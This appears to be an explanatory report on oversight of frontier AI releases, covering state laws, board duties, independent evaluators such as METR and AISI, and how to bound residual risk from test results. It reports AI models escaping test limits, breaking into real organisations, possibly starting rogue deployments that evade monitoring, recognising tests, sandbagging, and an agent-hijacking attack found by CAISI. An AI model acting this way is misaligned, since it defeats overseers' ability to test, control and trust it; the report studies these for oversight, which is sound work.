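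A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own procedures, not whether a model is safe. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the tests were poor. The audit is annual, so a company could release several models between audits. OpenAI, for example, published system cards for Astra and GPT-6.2 less than three months apart. But an auditor could discover that executives routinely skipped a step in their own procedure, which an outsider who tests only the model would be unlikely to notice.

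Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says in a fact sheet that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The fact sheet does not list the board among the recipients. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

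### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It will also designate an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor or evaluator.

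The last commitment gives outside findings a more direct route to directors than any of the three state laws does. But nobody can enforce it because the Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The four commitments also set no deadline, do not require companies to publish anything, and do not give the committee power to stop a release. They don't explain what makes a committee independent, so OpenAI could argue that its existing committee qualifies, despite the overlap with the company's board.

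By mid-November, no signatory appeared to have announced an auditor or a new board committee specifically to fulfil the Accord. OpenAI's four new outside assessors and its existing safety committee resemble the third and fourth commitments. But Altman had promised to let evaluators in before the Accord, and the committee predates that promise, so neither is evidence that the Accord changed anything.

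Existing law may give the Accord some indirect force. California prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to have an independent auditor when it had none could break that law. The signatories also acknowledged that turning the commitments into legislation may make sense.

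| Instrument | Must a report exist before release? | Must an outsider take part? | Must the board see the findings? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, but the AI Office may get the full version later | Yes, with two exceptions | It oversees the process but need not read the report | The Commission, through the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Yes, by the time of release | No, but the company discloses any involvement | Only employees' reports of danger or violations | State attorney general |
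| New York RAISE Act | Yes, by the time of release | No, but the company discloses any involvement | No | State attorney general; the new office for registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, by the time of release | Yes, for an annual compliance audit from 2028 | The audit goes to the state and, in part, the public | State attorney general |
| White House Accord | No | Yes | Yes, through a committee | Nobody |

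### What Delaware courts said boards lacked

Delaware law requires directors to oversee the company's main risks, though it does not prescribe a safety report. The state's Court of Chancery set out this duty in 1996, in a case about the healthcare company Caremark. Shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such risks to the board, or who have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for many years courts dismissed most of these claims at an early stage.

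*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim could survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker in Texas, recalled all its products in 2015 after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated its factories. Three people died. A shareholder obtained the board's records and alleged that it had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it, and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received alarming inspection reports and positive tests for listeria. The minutes did not show that managers had told the board about these, although directors had heard good news, including that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

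Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had sanitation manuals, that government inspectors visited its factories, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that none of this showed the board itself had tried to monitor food safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the court considered the safety of its product "mission critical".

In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, which regulators had certified, had killed 346 people less than five months apart. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. They also alleged that managers reported to directors only when they chose to, and mostly passed on favourable or strategic information. The court also allowed a claim to proceed that the board had ignored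 a warning. Directors allegedly treated the first crash, in October 2018, as a public-relations problem and accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe.

Ignorance normally helps a director's defence, because nobody can consciously ignore a warning they never received. In these cases, it counted against the directors because they had no regular channel for receiving warnings. If a board never asks about the danger most likely to destroy the company, a court can infer that the directors did not try to do their job. Occasional briefings did not remove that inference, because managers had decided what went into them.

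### What the cases mean for AI companies

Both rulings came before trial, when the judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. They decided only that the claims against the directors could proceed. Both cases then settled, Boeing's for $237.5 million, so neither court found that a director had acted in bad faith. Neither ruling required a board to commission an independent report or to have the power to approve each product.

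Lawyers who apply these cases to AI companies reason by analogy. They first treat the prevention of catastrophic harm as mission critical for a developer. This is convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses depend on a small number of powerful models, but less so for Google, which could lose an AI product and still have a large advertising business.

A harder step is to show that directors neglected a legal obligation rather than took a bad business risk, because Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for such risks. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety laws, but AI developers had few comparable laws until recently. SB 53 brings large AI developers closer to those industries because they now break the law if they do not follow their own frameworks. A board that never asked whether the company was following its framework would be in a weaker position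 than before.

OpenAI's committee has formally requested two delays, which is good evidence that some information reaches it, so it would be difficult to claim that the board had no system at all. Shareholders might instead argue that directors ignored warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, but they would have to show that the directors had received them. OpenAI has not disclosed whether they received any.

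In 2023, the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes passing serious warnings upward. A head of safety at a Delaware company who kept an alarming result from the chief executive or the board could therefore face a claim, but again only if shareholders could show bad faith.

Shareholders bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf to recover its losses, so people injured by a model would need a different kind of claim. OpenAI and Anthropic have had far fewer shareholders than a listed company, although OpenAI's reported plan to sell shares to the public would create many more potential plaintiffs. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders to bring such a lawsuit, which is one reason its agreements with the attorneys general matter.

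### Defensive paperwork

The main objection to these duties is that they encourage companies to write documents for regulators and courts instead of for the people deciding on a release. A lawyer editing a safety report may remove a frank doubt because a plaintiff could quote it later. Specialists may spend time updating descriptions instead of testing models. A board can also set up a committee, receive a long presentation every quarter and record the discussion in its minutes without understanding the risk, and Delaware courts would probably find it hard to call that bad faith.

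State laws punish a company for breaking its own framework but set few standards for how demanding the framework must be. The safest course for a company may therefore be to make modest commitments and document them well. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

The EU Code has some provisions to limit unnecessary work. A company must normally update the Model Report for each of its most capable models every six months, but it can skip the update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. It can also reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

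The Blue Bell case is the best reply to the objection. The company had inspections, tests and manuals, and people there knew about the contamination, but no rule required managers to report bad results to the directors. More documents of the same kind would not have helped, but a standing item on the board's agenda might have. Without such a rule, each manager has to decide whether to report bad news, knowing that it could delay a product and that nobody will notice if they keep quiet.

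The objection is strongest against broad descriptions of company processes and much weaker against specific duties to disclose. The EU Code requires companies to state the conditions that would invalidate their argument for release, which is hard to do vaguely because a reader can check later whether those conditions have occurred. The state laws would help directors more if they required companies to give the board that part of the safety report before release, along with any outside evaluator's findings in the evaluator's own words. This would add almost no paperwork, since a developer that follows the EU Code already has to write the justification and attach the available outside reports.

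## Commissioning an independent report

A chief executive or board committee that wants an outside opinion before a release should first work out which findings would change the decision. The answer determines whom to ask, what they need to see, when they have to finish and whether the work is worth paying for.

### Which findings would change the decision

Suppose a company's staff estimate a 4% chance that a model's safeguards are inadequate. Releasing the model with inadequate safeguards would cause a loss of 100 units, counting the harm to everyone affected. Withholding it would cause a loss of 6 units whether or not the safeguards are adequate. The expected loss from a release, meaning the average over many such decisions, is 4% of 100, or 4 units. Since 4 is less than 6, the company should release the model if it has no further evidence.

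An outside evaluator now offers a test that costs 0.5 units. It catches 80% of inadequate safeguards but raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where the safeguards are adequate. The company plans to withhold the model after an alarm and release it otherwise.

| Safeguards | Test result | Chance | Decision | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Alarm | 3.2% | Withhold | 6 | 0.192 |
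| Inadequate | No alarm | 0.8% | Release | 100 | 0.800 |
| Adequate | Alarm | 9.6% | Withhold | 6 | 0.576 |
| Adequate | No alarm | 86.4% | Release | 0 | 0 |

With the test, the company's expected loss falls to 1.568 units, or about 2.07 including the test's price. That is roughly half the expected loss without the test.

An alarm raises the chance that the safeguards are inadequate from 4% to 25%. Executives would be wrong to dismiss an alarm on the grounds that three in four are false, because withholding the model has a lower expected loss than releasing it once that chance exceeds 6%.

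The test is worth nothing if the company would release the model whatever the result. The expected loss stays at 4 units, and the company has spent another 0.5 units on the test. A very weak test is equally useless. If it caught fewer than about 15% of inadequate safeguards, with the same rate of false alarms, the chance that the safeguards are inadequate would be below 6% even after an alarm.

The example also shows why a company might not want a test that would benefit everyone. If it expects to bear only 20 of the 100 units of harm, it loses 5 units on average by releasing after an alarm and 6 by withholding, so it would release anyway. Overconfident executives who put the chance of inadequate safeguards at 1% would also expect the company to lose more from the test than it gained. Both are reasons for the board committee to commission the work, or at least to have the company write down,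 before anyone knows the result, how it will respond to an alarm.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities to the nearest percent, and evaluators rarely know how many inadequate safeguards their tests miss. But estimating the probabilities makes people name a finding that would stop the release. For example, a company could decide before testing what refusal rate on forbidden cyber requests would be low enough to delay the release.

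### Choosing the work and its terms

The company can ask an outsider to test the model or to review the company's safety report. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of several abilities, including long autonomous tasks, deception and cyberattack. Each team used its own methods to assess a particular ability, so none judged the whole case for release. A reviewer can judge that case, but usually has to rely on the developer's results. Testing is better when the main doubt is whether the safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker, and a review is better when staff have plenty of results but disagree about what they mean.

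A narrow scope tends to produce more reliable answers. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing a system of several agents instead of a single model adds many sources of variation to the results. But a narrow scope also lets a company leave out the question it least wants answered. The contract should let evaluators add their own questions and require them to list what they did not examine.

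It should also name the version of the model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. Early access gives evaluators more time, but later training can change what the model does. The developer should therefore tell evaluators about any changes and let them repeat the most important tests on the version it intends to release.

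Evaluators also need to know which safeguards are switched on. Cyber tests with weakened safeguards can be dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Before these tests start, the contract should settle who is responsible for containing the model and who reports an escape.

A reviewer needs access to the unredacted safety report, the underlying results and the staff who produced them, as well as to the model.

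The time evaluators have affects what they find. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time and with only simple software to help the models carry out tasks. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

The time allotted for a review should start when the evaluators have the evidence rather than when they arrive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

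METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment for risk assessments. Its *Featured Research* discloses that it accepts access and tokens, in effect free use of models, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A company that pays an evaluator should fix the fee in advance, pay it whatever the findings, and avoid giving the evaluator other work that depends on the company's goodwill.

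Redaction is harder to settle because the information companies most want to protect may also be relevant to the risk. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything evaluators learned inside the company, the developer can effectively veto their report. A better contract lists the categories of information the developer may remove and lets evaluators disclose where it removed something and whether that affects their conclusions.

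Evaluators also need the right to publish their disagreements, including criticism of the developer's reasoning. Even with that right, they may hold back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face, but they changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They acknowledged they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

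### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR has twice reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The reports do not cover people who misuse a model, for example to make biological weapons.

The first review began on 20 August 2025 and covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier threshold decision. The METR team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and had permission to ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

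METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that it knew of no unusual reason the test results would be misleading and had not held back essential information about the model's abilities. METR asked the company to let employees see the answers, since they might notice a false one. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

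The most valuable result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An evaluator who only tested the model would probably not have found this error.

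METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about what its alignment tests could rule out. METR called an issue "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty to a claim but did not change the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report.

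METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so the public has to trust METR's account of them.

METR also examined how extensive the redactions were, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between the two organisations. It found the redactions reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the missing information in general terms. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to check METR's review before publication, and Anthropic made no changes.

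The second review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and was faster than the first. Anthropic shared its draft report on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and the next day METR submitted reviews of both versions for Anthropic's publication check. Its review of the new version no longer listed two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the developer changed after criticism.

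In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the main conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, which concerned whether the model could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It objected that Anthropic had not properly investigated whether the model recognised tests as artificial.

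They also criticised the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured them. A director who saw only the final count would have thought Anthropic's experts had agreed from the start.

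Anthropic resolved some of METR's concerns in private. For instance, it admitted that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this second review but did not, and METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Even if a company never uses its veto, reviewers who know about it may soften a criticism before the company sees it.

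### One report on four companies

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

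The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents probably could not have made these deployments highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but predicted that highly robust deployments would become more plausible in the following months.

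The assessment examined companies rather than a particular product. In a progress report, METR (2026) called this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. METR's view is persuasive for dangers that arise while employees use a model internally, because a review at public release would come too late. But a periodic assessment can miss the newest model, as Anthropic's Risk Reports can.

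The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication and could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, but they had no right to approve the report. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also let any company withdraw silently until the company had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

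METR openly acknowledged its dependence on the companies. It left out some unflattering claims it did not consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That makes METR easier to trust on its main conclusions, but its not criticising a particular company is only weak evidence in that company's favour.

### Government institutes

Government institutes can bring security expertise that a small nonprofit may lack. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand the system, and CAISI later attacked the released version.

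CAISI found two previously unknown flaws but at first thought attackers could not exploit them. Its experts later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have given OpenAI false reassurance.

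OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A late finding is much less disruptive when a quick software fix is enough than when the developer has to retrain or withdraw the model.

The UK's AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, and in GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI gave it non-public versions with some protections removed, and the two organisations met weekly. AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI made changes in response, including retraining models. This kind of collaboration can improve a model before customers get it. But executives may hear only that staff have fixed the reported flaws, so they should also ask AISI how much it had time to test and what it expects to find if it keeps testing.

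A company cannot count on government testing for every release. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that on 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving AISI early access to their models. During such a block, a developer that normally relies on AISI needs another evaluator with similar expertise, and may have trouble finding one quickly.

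### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can ask about decisions while staff are still making them, so they depend less on a finished safety report.

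Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish in negotiations over the details. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 5 October, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter from evaluators demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

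Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it is generally willing to seek internal approval to share it when there is a strong reason. The embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

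These terms give METR more freedom than it had in March. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic justifies its approval rights over new evaluators by saying they are still learning how its models work. A right to comment would deal with honest mistakes just as well, without giving Anthropic the power to suppress a correct finding.

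Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

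Anthropic also requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, which is harder to reconcile with its choice of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. The evaluators' open letter opposes other significant business between an embedded evaluator and the developer it assesses. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the joint business gives it a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

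OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with its four outside assessors are narrower. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. thezvi quotes a term that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

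Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer assessment planned for early 2027 would include information on how test results influence release decisions, which is what executives and directors most need an outsider to examine. OpenAI agreed to a narrower survey of misalignment than METR had proposed. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

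Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, and a written promise to protect employees who take part would make those interviews more useful.

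### When the review arrives after the release

METR's three reports on Anthropic and the four companies all came too late to inform the release of the models they covered, except perhaps for internal models that the companies had not yet released.

| METR's work | Public release | METR's work began | METR's work ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
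| Review on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Frontier Risk Report | Not tied to one release | 16 February 2026 | 19 May 2026 |

TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* covered the launch of Opus 4 five months before METR published its review. The gap was shorter for Opus 4.6, but METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Executives deciding on the release could not have had that evidence, and METR might have been less reassuring without it.

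Timing is also a problem in later work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) came out in May and covers Anthropic's analysis of automated research in a report from February. But outsiders can evaluate a model before release, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing a summary in June.

The earlier example shows roughly how much less a test is worth when its result arrives late. Before release, the test saves about 1.93 units after its price, so the company should wait for the result unless the delay costs more than that. If the result arrives after half the harm from inadequate safeguards has already happened, and withdrawing the model costs the same 6 units as withholding it, the saving falls to about 0.33 units. If withdrawal costs 12 units because customers now depend on the model, the late test is no longer worth its price.

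Delay has drawbacks, but METR produced its first review of the Opus 4.6 report in two weeks, and a company can start sharing drafts while its staff are still testing. OpenAI also delayed Astra by weeks, and a reviewer could have used some of that time.

Disputes over redacting confidential material need not delay the report to the board, because they concern what the public may read, and directors already have access to the company's secrets. The evaluator can send the unredacted report to the board committee and the executives on the same day, and negotiate the public version after the decision. The contract should guarantee this, because otherwise executives could hold back the whole report while lawyers discuss a few paragraphs.

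A late review can still improve the next decision, but only if the company acts on it. In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic find better ways to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities and test whether models can distinguish an evaluation from real use. Anthropic responded to some of METR's other advice, including on how it trains models' reasoning, but METR raised the first two issues again in its review of Opus 4.6, after customers had begun using the model. Before approving a release, a board committee could ask executives which of the last review's recommendations they have not carried out, and have the reviewer check the answer.

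## From test results to a statement of residual risk

A reviewer or director can judge a developer's conclusion only if the developer shows how it reached that conclusion from the test results. A refusal rate of 91.5% is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Someone also has to explain which harm the test relates to, how the model could contribute to it, how far the safeguards reduce the danger, and how much danger remains. Each step adds assumptions, and an untested one can make the conclusion wrong.

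### From a threat to the risk that remains

Assessing residual risk starts with a threat scenario, which describes who or what could cause harm and how the model would help. OpenAI tracks a danger under its Preparedness Framework only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal route to the harm, and staff must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, it must go beyond what people could do with the tools available in about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

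Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a scenario in which individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It expects a chemical catastrophe to require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities time to notice.

Capability evidence shows how much the model would help the people in the scenario. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, while others had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% and the Claude group 63%, give or take 13 points. Anthropic had set 2.8 times the control group's score as the threshold for its stronger set of safeguards. The Claude group's score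 was 2.53 times the control group's, which is below the threshold, but the top of its range, 76%, would exceed it at about three times.

Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, since every model at least as capable as Opus 4 now gets those safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it leaves a gap in the statement of residual risk, because nobody ran the trial to measure how much Opus 4.6 would help someone who got past them.

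The company also admits that it cannot easily estimate real danger from such scores. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and staff have to test the model on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

Evidence for a safeguard has to show that it works and that it is switched on. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The classifiers were still off there when Anthropic published its February 2026 report. More thorough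 testing of the classifiers would not have revealed this, so a safety report should list which traffic each safeguard covers and how staff checked.

Anthropic's August report, as described in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), breaks the risk from misaligned models into the probability that a problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. Multiplying the three gives the residual risk, which is the expected harm that remains. thezvi accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Even rough estimates are useful, though, because they show which term the conclusion depends on most.

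Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low in February to low in August. According to thezvi, the company's individual claims still pointed to "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it was less certain of them. A safety report should allow for uncertainty in this way, since the whole argument may be wrong even if each step looks sound.

Anthropic also reports both its marginal risk and an "absolute" risk, the level the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. Withdrawing any single model would barely reduce the danger, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the five together created a large risk, which the absolute figure would show. OpenAI avoids a similar problem in its threshold for biological weapons by comparing the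 help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021. A rival's release therefore cannot make a new model seem less capable, although OpenAI can still take the rival into account when it chooses safeguards.

### What it means to find nothing

If testers make 300 attempts to get forbidden help from a model and all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual method is to find the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%. For 300 attempts, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of just under 1%. For large *n*, a shortcut is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

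This value is the 95% upper bound. At a true rate of 1%, attackers would succeed about 1,000 times in 100,000 attempts.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this allows in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower. It also does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the tests. One success in 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

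A director who reads that Astra attacked the decoys in none of its runs should therefore ask how many runs there were, because the score would be zero after either 30 clean runs or 3,000.

A small test can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that had mistakenly given them internet access. thezvi puts the number of runs with that access at 141,006. If each break-in came from a single run, about one run in 47,000 led to a break-in, and a sample of 300 runs would have had roughly a 0.6% chance of including at least one.

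Success rates per attempt can also mislead, because attackers can try again. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance. If the other 8.5% all produced usable help and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within eight attempts and a 90% chance within 26. Blocking the account after two attempts would limit the chance to about 16%, unless the attacker could open another account. Executives therefore need to see the refusal rate alongside the evidence on monitoring.

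All these calculations treat the attempts as a random sample of what the model will face, which red-team attempts are not. The testers, who play the attacker, choose methods they know and stop when their time runs out. They may be more skilled than most people who misuse a model, which would make the average danger look too high, but less skilled or patient than the few attackers who matter most. Once one of those attackers publishes a method that works, thousands of others can copy it.

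The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten tricks, each with 30 different wordings. If every wording of a trick succeeds or fails together, the testers have only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. Even that figure covers only the kinds of trick the testers thought of. A report should include the number of separate tricks as well as the number of attempts, and describe how much time and skill the testers had.

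The inference is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. If it behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, clean results from tests it recognised show little about how it will behave with customers. If it recognised 270 of the 300 tests, only 30 remain as evidence of its normal behaviour, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%.

According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its August report that a model's recognition that it is being tested only partly undermines the company's alignment assessments. thezvi objects that it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerous. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, a harmless model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time,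 a pass lowers the chance only to 4.8%, so it is almost no evidence of safety.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar (2026) quotes the company's account of one break-in. The model, Mythos 5, correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Testers should therefore report how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested and whether its behaviour changed when it did. This will miss cases in which the model recognised a test but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

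OpenAI's framework covers a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than under real conditions. The company plans to find a way to draw out the model's real ability, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on it. Assuming the limit is safer when staff cannot tell whether their method worked.

### A small safety case

A safety case puts these steps into an order that a reader can check. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI and proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Writers often leave out the arguments because they think it is obvious how the evidence supports the claims.

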